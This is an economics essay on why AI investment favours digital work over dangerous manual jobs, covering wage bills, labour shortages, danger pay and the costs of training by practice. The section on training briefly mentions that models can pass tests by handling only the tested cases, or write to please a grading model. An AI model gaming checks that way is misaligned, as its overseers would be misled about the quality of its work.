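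Evidence for the price effect comes from agriculture. Jacob Moscona found that after the Dust Bowl damaged soils in the American Midwest in the 1930s, crop research shifted toward the crops that had suffered most. Moscona and Karthik Sastry found a similar shift since the mid-twentieth century toward crops more exposed to extreme heat. If the market-size effect had been stronger than the price effect, breeders would have moved to the crops that were still doing well. The best-known evidence for path dependence is a study of car patents across 80 countries by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that a firm's earlier research on clean or dirty engines made its later research more likely to stay in the same field.

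All three effects are therefore real, but their strength varies by industry. Nobody has estimated them for digital and physical work together.

### One research cost, several wage bills

Market size is easier to judge in money. The wage bill (the number of workers multiplied by their pay) is a rough ceiling on what employers would spend each year on a technology that did those workers' jobs equally well.

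In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs can be done entirely from home and account for 46% of all wages. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), Kording and Marinescu put manual work at 44% of employment and 30% of earnings in 2023. The average manual worker therefore earned about 68% of the average for all workers.

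The table applies these shares to a round $10 trillion in total American pay. Worker numbers come from the 2024 fatality data, which imply about 154 million full-time workers. The "ten dangerous occupations" are those with the highest rates in the earlier table of fatal injuries, from loggers to construction labourers. The calculation uses the average manual wage for all ten. The last column spreads the same hypothetical $10 billion research cost over each market.

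| Market (US) | Workers | Annual pay | $10bn of research as a share of one year's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that can be done from home | 57 million | $4.6 trillion | 0.2% |
| All manual occupations | 68 million | $3.0 trillion | 0.3% |
| Ten dangerous occupations | 8.4 million | $370 billion | 2.7% |
| Truck drivers | 3.7 million | $164 billion | 6% |
| Roofers | 214,000 | $9.5 billion | 105% |
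| Loggers | 46,000 | $2.0 billion | 490% |

These figures are rough, because pilots earn far more than the average manual worker and much of a farmer's income is profit rather than wages. But no plausible correction would change the ranking, since the wage bill for jobs that can be done from home is about 12 times that of the ten dangerous occupations combined and over 2,000 times that of logging.

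If a developer's annual sales equaled 1% of the wage bill, sales in the market for remote work would be $46 billion a year, enough to recover the $10 billion research cost in under three months. Recovering it from the ten dangerous occupations would take almost three years. In logging, sales would be $20 million a year, less than the interest on $10 billion. A machine for loggers must therefore cost far less to develop, or share most of its technology with machines that have a larger market.

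The ten occupations are also largely separate markets. A machine that fells trees can't lay shingles, whereas the same language model can write code and summarise contracts, so one training run serves many professions. Truck driving is the exception among dangerous jobs, because a single driving system could serve millions of workers' routes, and investors have spent billions on it.

Market size explains much less of why physical work as a whole gets so little investment. Manual occupations account for 30% of American pay, about two-thirds of the share that goes to jobs that can be done from home. If investment followed wages, robots and vehicles would get far more than 5% of private AI funding. Something else must explain the gap, such as higher research costs for machines that work in the physical world, or a smaller share of the wage bill left for the seller after hardware costs.

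The figures in the table may also explain why investors like general-purpose robots. A robot that could do most manual tasks would have a $3 trillion market in the United States alone, and its developer could spread the cost of research across that whole market. The few thousand robots that loggers might buy would add only a little to sales. Engineers may not be able to build such a robot, but the potential profit gives investors a reason to fund the attempt, whether or not they care about making logging safer.

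### When cheap digital work makes physical work the bottleneck

Many products need both digital and physical work, though the comparison so far treats the two markets as separate. An architect's drawings are worth little without builders, and if AI makes drawings almost free, builders' time becomes the main limit on how many houses go up.

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, built a model of this situation. They divide the economy into an "intelligence" sector, for work that people can do virtually, and a physical sector, for work that requires a body or a machine to be present. Total output is

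Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is physical output, I is intelligence output and τ is the weight of the physical sector. The number ρ sets how well one can replace the other. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ), and when ρ is negative the economy needs both together.

Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67. If the two sectors have equal weight and each starts at 1, total output is also 1, and doubling either sector raises it by 36%. If intelligence output grows to 10 while physical output stays at 1, total output reaches only 2.1. Doubling intelligence output then adds 11%, while doubling physical output adds 72%. As long as physical output stays at 1, total output can't rise above about 2.8, however much intelligence output grows.

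Körding and Marinescu call this levelling-off "intelligence saturation". In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they illustrate it with a baseball batter. A smarter brain would help the batter predict where the ball is going, but some balls would still be out of reach.

The numbers above imply that inventors would earn a growing reward for anything that expands physical output, including robots. The term (N₁/N₂)^(1/σ) in Acemoglu's model represents the same force. Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation holds physical capital fixed while AI takes over intelligence tasks. They also simulate increases in physical capital, but their model has no inventors who could respond to the reward by building better robots. A commenter on their article objected that AI might design robots and the factories to produce them, which would loosen the physical limit.

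The elasticity of 0.6 is also borrowed, from research on how easily American manufacturers substitute machines for workers. Kording and Marinescu use it because no one has directly measured substitution between physical and intelligence output, which they argue economists should do. If customers readily accept a video consultation in place of a visit, or a virtual tour in place of a trip, the true figure is higher and the bottleneck weaker. But a digital substitute for a roof is hard to imagine, so the figure probably differs a great deal between industries.

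In the model, automation could also weaken the case for robots. As AI takes over office tasks, displaced workers look for physical jobs, and their competition holds down wages there. In the baseline simulation, wages first rise with automation and later fall. An employer who can hire a former bookkeeper cheaply as a construction labourer has less reason to buy a machine. The bottleneck makes physical output more valuable, but some of that value may go to the owners of land and equipment, leaving the labourer no more expensive to hire than before.

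Digital technology has also become cheaper much faster than robots have. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. The average inflation-adjusted price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or about 5% a year. At those rates, companies will automate digital tasks first even if extra output is worth most in physical tasks.

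The prediction becomes stronger over a much longer horizon. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, considers an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as knowing how to do all useful work with a finite amount of computing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of that work or its value rises without limit, and supplementary if growth can continue without either.

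Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If computers did only some of it and people did the rest, the computers' part would expand as computing power grew, while the human part would stay the same size. At some point, an extra unit of computing would add more if it went to the human part, so it would go there.

His examples of bottlenecks include food, shelter, energy, infrastructure and logistics, which rely on farmers, roofers, electricians and truck drivers. His examples of supplementary work include design, customer support and the work of judges, much of which is digital. In the long run, his theory therefore favours automating many of the dangerous jobs that investors now pass over, while some office work could stay with people because replacing them would be a poor use of computing power.

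Restrepo assumes, however, that computers can control whatever hardware a job requires. He treats computing and energy as a single bundle of resources that can do both physical and mental work. His proof doesn't show how long roofing would take to automate. In his model, when computing power is the limit, each group of workers first loses the tasks that need the least computing. When the limit is knowing how to do a task, computers take over tasks in whatever order researchers solve them, and dangerous ones could come last.

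Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, question whether computing can replace everything that is scarce. Rare-earth minerals, materials, energy and space might continue to limit growth. This objection applies more strongly to robots than to software, since robots need all of these and every additional robot needs more metal and motors. They also point out that a technology can work for a long time before it becomes profitable.

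Funding for robots rose sharply in 2026, as we would expect from a bottleneck. Some wage evidence also fits. Construction workers on data-centre projects earn an average of about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other projects, according to figures from the hiring platform Skillit reported in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Electrical work makes up an estimated 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data centre. In this case, the growth of digital technology has directly increased demand for manual workers, and Restrepo's model predicts temporary pay premiums for workers whose tasks machines can't yet do.

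The premium might partly reflect longer hours or more demanding work. More importantly, the new investment hasn't gone mainly to the trades that are short of people. The largest funding round of early 2026 went to robotaxis, and companies that automate electrical work or roofing are hard to find in the funding data. If a shortage of builders were the main cause of the investment, construction robots should have been among the first to receive it.

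Technical progress explains the rise in robotics funding at least as well as a bottleneck in physical labour does. Advances in language models have made robots easier to program, which raises η, the productivity of research on physical tasks. Investors would then fund robots even if physical labour were no scarcer than before. Wages could eventually help distinguish the two explanations, because a bottleneck should raise physical workers' pay relative to office workers' across the economy, not just on data-centre sites. For now, the rise in funding is weak evidence for the bottleneck argument.

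### When manual workers become scarce

Past labour shortages provide a better test, because economists can compare places that had a shortage with places that did not. The theory first needs a small change to cover robots that replace workers. In the two-sector model, machines help workers, so a larger workforce means a larger market for machines. The cost of a robot that replaces a worker, however, has to compete with that worker's wage.

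Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, therefore use a model in which a firm automates a task if

W/A > P_M

where W is the wage, A is how productive a worker is compared with the machine, and P_M is the cost of renting the machine. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and does twice as much as the machine. The machine then has to cost less than $25,000 a year. Higher wages always make automation more attractive in this model, whatever the elasticity of substitution between workers.

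Acemoglu and Restrepo test this idea using ageing populations. Younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work, so a country where the workforce ages quickly runs short of them. The researchers compared each country's increase in industrial robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014 with the change in its ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone explains about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. A rise of ten percentage points in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, when the average increase was three.

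The link between ageing and robot adoption could run the other way, for instance if robots took jobs and discouraged young immigrants from coming. To deal with this, "Demographics and Automation" predicts ageing from birth rates in earlier decades, which later robots can't have affected, and finds a very similar pattern. Current and future ageing predicted robot adoption, while past ageing did not. The paper estimates that if the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robots between the two countries would be half as large.

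Ageing countries also patented and exported more automation technology. There was no such increase for computers or for tools that still need a human operator, which makes it less likely that ageing countries were simply more inventive in general. Through exports, a machine that Japan develops because it lacks workers can end up in a factory in a country with no labour shortage.

This is strong evidence that inventors turn to automating physical work when the people who do it become scarce. But the study looks at industrial robots and concentrates on manufacturing. A factory can fix a robot to a level floor and bring it the same part every few seconds. We can't conclude from the results whether a shortage of roofers would lead to a roofing robot.

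The Bracero programme brought about half a million Mexican workers to American farms before the government ended it in 1964. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) found no noticeable rise in farm wages afterward, even though in theory fewer workers should mean higher pay. They attribute this to farms mechanising so readily that demand for labour fell along with the supply.

Acemoglu and Restrepo write that the farms adjusted by adopting mechanical harvesters and by switching to crops that suited machines better. Some dangerous work, such as roofing, doesn't allow that kind of switch, because a city can't replace its roofs with something easier to automate. Where switching isn't possible, a labour shortage could lead to much less mechanisation.

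Clemens and colleagues studied what farmers bought, so their work doesn't show whether the shortage led to new inventions. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2023), Shmuel San found that patents rose sharply after 1964 for the crops that had depended most on Bracero workers, especially for the most labour-intensive tasks. Together, the studies show that farmers adopted and inventors developed more technology for hard outdoor work within a few years of the labour shortage.

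Cheap labour has had the opposite effect. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri found that stagnant wages slowed the spread of tractors in the United States before 1940. Lewis found that between 1980 and 1990, American metalworking plants adopted less automation in cities that received more low-skilled immigrants.

The most direct evidence on wages comes from Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous, Morten Olsen and Carlo Zanella (2022). They identified automation patents from the patents' text, linked them to the companies that filed them, and added economic data from 41 countries. According to Acemoglu's summary, they found that higher wages for low-skilled workers led to more automation patents. Germany's Hartz reforms, which weakened worker protections in the early 2000s, coincided with a fall in automation innovation.

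In these studies, inventors responded to the cost of manual work in factories and on farms, which makes it hard to argue that they ignore such work out of habit or prejudice. But in every case they were responding to a shortage of workers or a change in pay, not to the number of injuries. A farmer who bought a harvester in 1965 did so because the pickers had gone. Danger can steer inventors in the same way only as far as employers have to pay for it through higher wages, insurance premiums or fines.

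## What danger costs an employer

Danger makes an employer pay more in wages, insurance premiums and fines. The employer also loses working time after an accident and sometimes has to pay for a lawsuit. Using a machine to remove the danger saves the employer only these costs, even if the added safety is worth far more to the worker.

The saving also depends on whether the machine still needs a worker. A logging company that buys a harvester with an enclosed cab still has to pay the driver, so apart from any gain in output, it saves only the costs of danger. A machine that felled trees without a driver would also save the whole wage.

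### Insurance, lost time, lawsuits and fines

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays an injured worker's medical bills and part of their lost wages, regardless of fault. *Workers’ Compensation* (Murphy and Welch, 2026), the National Academy of Social Insurance's annual report, found that it cost American employers $0.98 per $100 of covered payroll in 2023. The programmes covered nearly 150 million jobs and close to $11 trillion in wages, so employers spent about $108 billion, or about $720 per job. Benefits came to $64.1 billion. Between 2022 and 2023, the cost fell relative to payroll in 43 of 51 jurisdictions, which left employers with slightly less to gain from safer equipment.

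Insurers start with a rate for the type of work, so a roofing company pays far more per $100 of payroll than an accounting firm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that, for many employers, the insurer then raises or lowers the premium according to how the company's injuries and benefit payments compare with those of similar companies. The economist Alexandre Mas points out in *Non-Wage Amenities* (2025), a review of research on working conditions, that this only partly rewards prevention. A roofing company that buys safer equipment therefore shares some of the gain with the insurer and its other customers.

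In return for this insurance, American workers generally give up the right to sue their employer over an injury, but they can still sue the manufacturer of a faulty machine. A company that sells a roofing robot therefore takes on a legal risk that the roofing contractor mostly avoids, which is a reason to be cautious about entering the business.

Insurance also covers much of the pay for time lost to injury. In Italy, the employer pays for the first three days of an injured worker's absence. The national insurer then pays 60% of the average daily wage until day 90 and 75% after that (Del Prato and Lattanzio, 2026, *Workplace Injury Risk and the Gender Wage Gap*). The employer still loses money if a crew has to stop work or train a replacement. A company is fined only if an inspector finds that it broke safety rules, so one that follows the rules pays no fine even if someone dies.

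### Extra pay for risk

The remaining cost is extra pay, which does not appear separately in the accounts because it is part of the wage. Extra pay for a worse feature of a job, such as danger, is called a compensating wage differential, an idea that goes back to Adam Smith. If two jobs need the same skills and pay the same, nobody who knows the risks will choose the more dangerous one. The employer offering that job must either pay more or make it safer, and will buy a safety device if it costs less than the extra pay.

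In the standard model, developed by the economist Sherwin Rosen, every worker requires some minimum extra pay to accept danger, and every company faces some cost to remove it. The workers with the lowest minimums take the dangerous jobs, and the companies for which removing danger costs most offer them. The extra pay settles at the level where the number of willing workers matches the number of dangerous jobs. An employer therefore has to pay only enough to attract the last worker it needs, not what a typical person would want for the risk. Logging has so few jobs that this last worker may be unusually tolerant of danger.

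Economists use such wage differences to calculate the value of a statistical life, which is the total that many people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death among them. It does not measure what any particular person's life is worth. Suppose 10,000 workers would each give up $1,370 a year to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed. The value of a statistical life is then the $13.7 million they would pay together to prevent one expected death.

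To estimate it, researchers compare the pay of many workers with the death rates in their jobs. Mas gives the usual equation as

w = α + βp + γX + ε

where w is a worker's wage and p is the expected number of deaths per 10,000 workers a year in that job. X stands for other things that affect pay, such as education, and γ for their effects. The constant α is a starting level of pay, and ε is whatever the equation fails to explain. The number β is the extra pay that goes with one more death per 10,000 workers, so the value of a statistical life is β × 10,000. If β is $1,370 a year, the result is again $13.7 million.

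American regulators use the value of a statistical life to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated since) gives $14.2 million for 2025 and $13.7 million for 2024. The department calculates these values by adjusting a 2013 estimate for inflation and growth in real incomes.

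### The price of an average job and of logging

Multiplying a job's death rate by the value of a statistical life gives the yearly premium that would compensate a worker for the risk of being killed. The latest death rates are for 2024, so the 2024 value is the right one to use. For the average American job, the calculation is

3.3/100,000 × $13.7 million = $452

and for logging it is

110.4/100,000 × $13.7 million = $15,125.

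The table repeats the calculation for other occupations and adds the total value of preventing every death in each.

| Workers (US, 2024) | Implied premium per worker per year | Value of preventing all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | $452 | $69.5 billion |
| Construction labourers | $2,165 | $4.6 billion |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | $3,521 | $13.0 billion |
| Underground mining machine operators | $4,877 | $164 million |
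| Roofers | $6,672 | $1.4 billion |
| Loggers | $15,125 | $699 million |

The premium for the average job is about 0.65% of mean annual pay, which was $69,770 in May 2025 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Tree fallers earned $57,740 on average that year, so the logging premium would be about 26% of their pay. Fallers probably face more risk than the average logger, since equipment operators hold 29,300 of the 40,400 logging jobs.

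The logging figure also applies the method to a larger risk than usual. Researchers usually estimate the value from small differences in risk, but a logger who works for 30 years at the present death rate has about a 1-in-30 chance of dying on the job. Most people would want more than a proportional payment for a risk that large, though people who choose logging may want less than most.

The 5,070 deaths from injury nationwide in 2024 come to $69.5 billion at the official value. American employers paid $12.4 trillion in wages and salaries that year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic income* series. If employers paid for those deaths in full, the national wage bill would rise by about 0.56%.

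### Injuries and disease

Non-fatal injuries cost more in total than deaths do. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* counts 3.95 million work injuries in 2024 that needed medical attention. Del Prato and Lattanzio studied Italian records of injuries that kept people off work for at least a week. They estimated that cutting the yearly chance of such an injury by one percentage point is worth about €440 a year to a man and €250 to a woman. Dividing by the change in risk gives about €44,000 and €25,000 per injury.

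If the American injuries cost about $40,000 each, they would total $158 billion, or 1.3% of the wage bill. This estimate is probably too high, because many injuries that need a doctor don't keep the worker off work for a week. The safety council's estimate of the cost of work injuries is similar, at $181.4 billion. Together, deaths and injuries would cost a little under 2% of wages.

Disease could raise the total far more. The Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward*, by the economists Peter Dorman and Leslie Boden, cites an estimate that 26,000 to 72,000 Americans die of occupational diseases each year. At the official value, those deaths would be worth $356 billion to $986 billion, or 3% to 8% of the wage bill. A lower value may be justified because many victims die in old age, but even a third of $356 billion exceeds the total for fatal injuries.

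Of the harms that dangerous work causes, employers are least likely to pay for occupational disease. Most of it goes unreported, and a lung disease may appear decades after the worker has left. A machine that keeps dust out of a stonecutter's lungs could therefore save the workshop almost nothing, even if it is worth a great deal to the stonecutter.

### Do employers pay the premium?

Fallers have one of the deadliest jobs in the country and earn 17% less than the average worker. Del Prato and Lattanzio find that injury rates in Italy are higher where wages are lower. Employers could still be paying a premium for danger, because people with more education and experience tend to get jobs that are both safer and better paid. A fair test therefore has to compare similar workers.

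Results depend heavily on how researchers make that comparison. In *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, Lavetti and Schmutte (2018) used records of all jobs in Brazil from 2003 to 2010. In a simple comparison, one more death per 1,000 workers went with about 16% lower pay, based on the coefficients that Mas reports. Once they allowed for education, occupation, industry and similar factors, the same added risk went with 32% higher pay. Following the same workers from job to job reduced the premium to 4%, and also allowing for differences between employers raised it to 19%, their preferred estimate.

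Del Prato and Lattanzio think the 4% estimate is too low because workers who move to a better employer often gain both safety and pay. If a labourer leaves a careless contractor for a well-run company, his risk falls as his wage rises, which hides any premium for danger in the data. They also separate employers from workers, and find that riskier companies pay more once the mix of workers and the companies' productivity are held constant.

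Dorman and Boden think that leaving employers and industries out of the analysis usually makes the premium for dangerous work look much larger than it is. An earlier study, *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited* (Dorman and Hagstrom, 1998), added industry-level variables to American survey data from 1982. The evidence for a premium then became doubtful, and non-union workers seemed to have both high risk and low pay.

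Risk is hard to measure. A convenience-store cashier on the night shift and a cashier in an expensive boutique share an occupation, but the first is much more likely to meet an armed robber. A study that gives both the same death rate mismeasures their risk, and random errors of this kind usually push the estimated premium toward zero. Using each employer's own death rate doesn't solve the problem, because most employers have no deaths in a given year. The average premium of $452 is also tiny compared with the differences in pay that other factors cause.

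Other errors raise the estimates. Mas describes a review for the Environmental Protection Agency in which Dan Black, Jose Galdo and Liqun Liu tried many versions of the wage equation on three datasets. Small changes to the equation produced large differences in the estimates, and many estimates were negative, which would mean that workers accept lower pay for more danger. Researchers are less likely to publish negative results, so the published average is too high. Regulators also choose among the published studies. The Department of Transportation dropped two wage studies when it set its value, partly because their results were "implausibly high".

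Experiments should help show whether workers receive extra pay for danger, but there are few. Mas compares two studies of randomly chosen safety inspections. In California, inspections reduced injuries by 9% without a detectable change in payroll. A study of American manufacturing plants found that hourly pay fell by 2% to 3% after an inspection, as expected if workers had been receiving extra pay for danger, but the plants may have cut pay because the repairs were expensive. Clearer evidence comes from Germany, where a ban on indoor smoking made bars and restaurants healthier places to work, and daily earnings in marginal jobs there fell by 2.5%.

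The dispute continues. *The New York Times* reported in January 2026 that the Environmental Protection Agency had stopped putting a monetary value on lives saved when it set limits for two air pollutants. The newspaper explained this value with the example of lumberjacks who are paid extra for risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) that there was no evidence for such pay. Some readers replied that newer studies do show a premium. Dorman, who joined the discussion, was generally not persuaded, but said he wouldn't be surprised to find a premium on Alaskan fishing boats, where everyone knows the risks and capable deckhands are scarce.

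That concession suggests that employers probably pay extra for dangerous work where workers can see the danger and have other offers, and pay little or nothing extra elsewhere. If so, the official value is a fair estimate of what safety is worth to people, but it doesn't reliably show how much a particular roofing contractor would save.

Even a real premium can be too small to pay for a machine. One reader of Gelman's post quoted the journal of William Brewer, who visited the mercury mines at New Idria, California, in the 1860s. Once a year, men cleaned the brick chambers where mercury vapour condensed. They earned $20 a day, high wages for the time, and Brewer noted that "there is no want of hands", though many ruined their health in three or four days. The mine therefore paid each man at most $80 for the job.

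### Why the premium falls short

Workers can demand higher pay for a danger only if they know about it. Employers often know more about the dangers of a job than applicants do and have a reason not to disclose them. Harm that develops slowly is especially easy to ignore. Another reader of *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* cited a report on workshops that cut artificial stone for kitchen counters, which releases dust that causes lung disease. Officials visited more than a hundred of these workshops in six months and saw nobody with adequate breathing protection during the most dangerous cutting. Dorman adds that people who need a risky job may persuade themselves that it is safe.

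Extra pay for dangerous work also depends on whether workers can find other jobs. Bender and Mridha found in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials* that Americans receive less extra pay for injury risk where local unemployment is high. *Labor Market Tightness, Wage Inequality and Workplace Amenities* found that in Hungary, a fall of five percentage points in unemployment raised pay for risk by 1.1%, about a fifth of what the study estimates a safer workplace is worth to workers. A labour shortage therefore encourages employers to automate dangerous work by raising both ordinary wages and the extra pay for risk. If AI pushed displaced office workers into physical jobs, both effects would reverse.

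Migrants often have the fewest alternatives. Dorman and Boden note that even the studies that find extra pay for dangerous work find less of it for immigrant, Black, non-union and low-paid workers. A roofer without legal status may not dare to report an injury, let alone ask for danger pay. Employers keep informal workers off the books, so they pay no insurance premiums for them.

Subcontracting separates the company that could buy a machine from the one that bears the cost of an accident. A developer who hires a roofing firm at a fixed price doesn't pay its insurance premiums directly, and the firm may hire self-employed roofers who bear the risk. A dangerous job would still cost the developer more if each subcontractor added the expected cost of accidents to its price, but the cheapest bid may come from a firm that has ignored the risk or gone without insurance. Each small subcontractor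 also has too little work to justify buying an expensive machine.

Insurance benefits are limited too. According to Dorman and Boden, workers who miss a week or more because of an injury lose about 20% of their earnings on average over at least the next ten years. Only half to three-quarters of those eligible for cash benefits receive them, and those who do recover less than a fifth of their lost wages. Someone earning $50,000 a year would lose about $100,000 over a decade and receive less than $20,000 in benefits. Well-informed workers with other job offers would ask for higher wages to cover the difference, so the employer would end up paying for it. If wages don't rise enough to cover it, the worker's family bears the loss.

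### What an inventor can charge for

Adding the 0.56% of wages for deaths to the 0.98% for insurance gives about 1.5% of payroll. This generously assumes that employers pay the whole wage premium for fatal risk. A device that prevented every injury at work but replaced no workers would save employers about that much, plus lost time, fines and any extra wages they now pay for non-fatal risk. Software that let them do the same work with 3% fewer staff would probably save them more.

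Danger matters more in logging, where the implied premium is a quarter of a faller's pay and insurance costs far more than average. But preventing every logging death would be worth only $699 million a year at the official value, and a manufacturer could collect just part of that. The equivalent figure for trucking is 19 times as large. Making employers pay the full cost of danger would therefore improve the prospects of logging machines, but it would not make logging a large market.

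An inventor selling to employers therefore looks mainly at the wage a machine would save, and many dangerous jobs pay modest wages. Construction and extraction workers earned a mean of $65,360 in May 2025, slightly below the national average, and half of all fallers earned less than $51,200. A program that replaces an office employee earning $120,000 can sell for more than twice as much as a machine that replaces a faller, even before counting the cost of building the machine.

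Companies that run remote mines and offshore oil platforms often pay high wages and also have to fly workers in, house them and feed them, so they save a large sum for each person they no longer need on site. Danger also delays production. After an underground blast, a crew has to wait for the fumes to clear, while a driverless machine can start sooner. The implied pay premium for fatal risk is a small part of these costs, at under $5,000 a year for an underground machine operator. Mining companies have bought driverless machines for some of these jobs, and wages, travel and lost production give them a reason to do so even where danger pay is low.

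## Why recorded and checkable tasks are cheap to learn

An inventor weighs what a machine would save its buyer against what it costs to get the machine to do the task. For AI, that cost depends largely on how systems learn. Current methods can train a system cheaply when people have left plenty of records of the work and a computer can check the result. Programming meets both conditions, while roofing and logging offer little of either, and much office work has no cheap way to check results.

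### Records first, then practice

Developers train a language model in two main steps. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the writer used more likely. Predicting the next line of a contract takes some knowledge of contracts, so the model gradually acquires it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* cites Codex, an early OpenAI coding model that learned from billions of lines of public code. Programmers had written that code for their own purposes, so OpenAI didn't have to pay anyone to produce it.

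A model that has only learned to predict text also reproduces its writers' mistakes. In the second step, reinforcement learning, it practises and gets a reward for good results. The reward is "verifiable" if it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. One round of practice goes as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a faulty program to repair.
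2. The model makes several attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
3. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training program makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

In one common version, the adjustment for attempt i depends on

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average for the group. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

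Practice therefore works only if the model already succeeds now and then. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of eight passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance, that falls to 0.008%, and nearly all the practice is wasted. Pre-training can raise a model's chance of success from the second level to the first. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its robotics team, figuratively described the benefit as "100X cheaper IQ points" in a 2021 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*. A field without records to pre-train on misses this benefit, so it starts at a large disadvantage.

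### What programming has and other office work lacks

Many public code collections keep every earlier version of a program, the programmers' discussion of each fault, and the tests that a repair has to pass. A developer can restore a project to its state before a repair, ask a model to fix the fault, and run the project's own tests on the result. SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied, consists of 2,294 problems of this kind.

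A model can sometimes pass the tests by writing code that handles only the tested cases, and a program that passes may still be slow or hard to maintain. But a flawed check that takes seconds is still very useful for training, and few occupations besides programming have one.

Managers leave e-mails and slides behind, but they make many decisions in conversation, and companies keep most of the records private. The decisions also can't be checked quickly. It may take two years to find out whether reorganising a department was a good idea, and even then nobody knows how well the old arrangement would have worked.

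Law has many public records because courts publish judgments and many filings. A program can check whether the cases cited in a brief exist, but not whether the argument will persuade a judge. Accounting is closer to programming because a program can check that the books balance, though balanced books can still have an expense in the wrong category.

When a task has no automatic check, developers can pay experts to grade the attempts. If a lawyer charges $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each brief, grading a million attempts costs $25 million. A second model can grade them for far less, but the model in training may then learn to write whatever gets a high score, which isn't always good legal work.

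Some physical tasks are easier to check than a legal brief. A sensor can confirm within a second that a bolt is tight enough, so the expensive part of practicing such a task is the attempt itself.

### The price of a million attempts

A rough calculation shows how much the costs can differ. All the inputs are assumptions except the robot price used later.

The coding task is to repair a small fault in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that a program can delete and recreate. Each attempt takes three minutes and costs five cents in computing. The physical task is to nail one shingle to a practice roof. The robot takes three minutes, and an attendant then takes two to pull out the nails and put everything back, so each robot makes 12 attempts an hour. The attendant costs $40 an hour and looks after two robots. Each robot, with its repairs and materials, costs another $10 an hour.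 The total is $30 per robot-hour, or $2.50 per attempt.

| | Coding task in a sandbox | Shingle on a practice roof |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt, with reset | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cost per attempt | $0.05 | $2.50 |
| Machine time for a million attempts | 50,000 hours | 83,000 hours |
| Machines in use | 10,000 sandboxes | 100 robots, 16 hours a day |
| Time until finished | 5 hours | 52 days |
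| Total cost | $50,000 | $2.5 million |

The physical task costs 50 times as much and takes 250 times as long to finish. The machine time differs by less than a factor of two, so most of the delay comes from having 100 robots instead of 10,000 sandboxes. A developer can rent sandboxes by the hour, but finishing the roofing practice in five hours would take almost 17,000 robots and more than 8,000 attendants to reset them. The robots would cost over $330 million at the average price of an industrial robot.

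Two-thirds of the robot's cost is the attendant's pay. If the robot could reset its own work just as quickly, the total would fall to about $830,000, still 17 times the cost of the coding practice. But many coding tasks take much longer than three minutes. A million three-hour attempts, each using $5 of computing, would cost $5 million, twice as much as the roofing practice, though they would still finish in under two weeks on 10,000 sandboxes. Software's advantage in time is therefore more dependable than its advantage in cost.

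Robotics companies can afford the $2.5 million it would cost for a robot to practise one variation of a task a million times. Physical Intelligence raised $600 million in one round. But a steep roof, a wet roof and a different type of shingle may each need more practice. Practising a thousand such variations a million times each would cost $2.5 billion, compared with $50 million for a thousand short coding tasks. Skills learned on one variation should reduce the practice needed for the next, but it is uncertain by how much.

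Training a robot in simulation requires no attendants and breaks no parts. The robotic hand that OpenAI presented in 2019 had 13,000 years of simulated experience, according to VentureBeat. A hundred real hands working without a break would have needed 130 years to collect as much. Even so, the best version unscrambled a Rubik's Cube in only about 20% to 60% of its attempts.

### Why management gets so few benchmarks

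If records and checks matter this much, AI development should be uneven within office work too. The benchmark survey by Wang and colleagues supports this. It found that researchers test AI heavily on programming and largely neglect management, although most management work is digital.

To measure the imbalance, Wang and colleagues sampled 10,288 benchmark tasks and had a language model match each one to fields of work and to skills. On a sample of 90 tasks, the model's matches agreed with those of two human checkers about 90% of the time. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports 8,622 matches for computer and mathematical work. That is about 45% of the 19,179 examples in the comparison, or six times the field's share of jobs. There are more examples than sampled tasks, probably because most tasks matched more than one field.

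Wang and colleagues used 860 of the 20,020 tasks in the largest benchmark and 300 of the 16,833 in the next largest, because the tasks in a big benchmark tend to resemble one another. Their shares, including the 45%, are therefore a better measure of the range of things researchers test than of the raw number of test problems.

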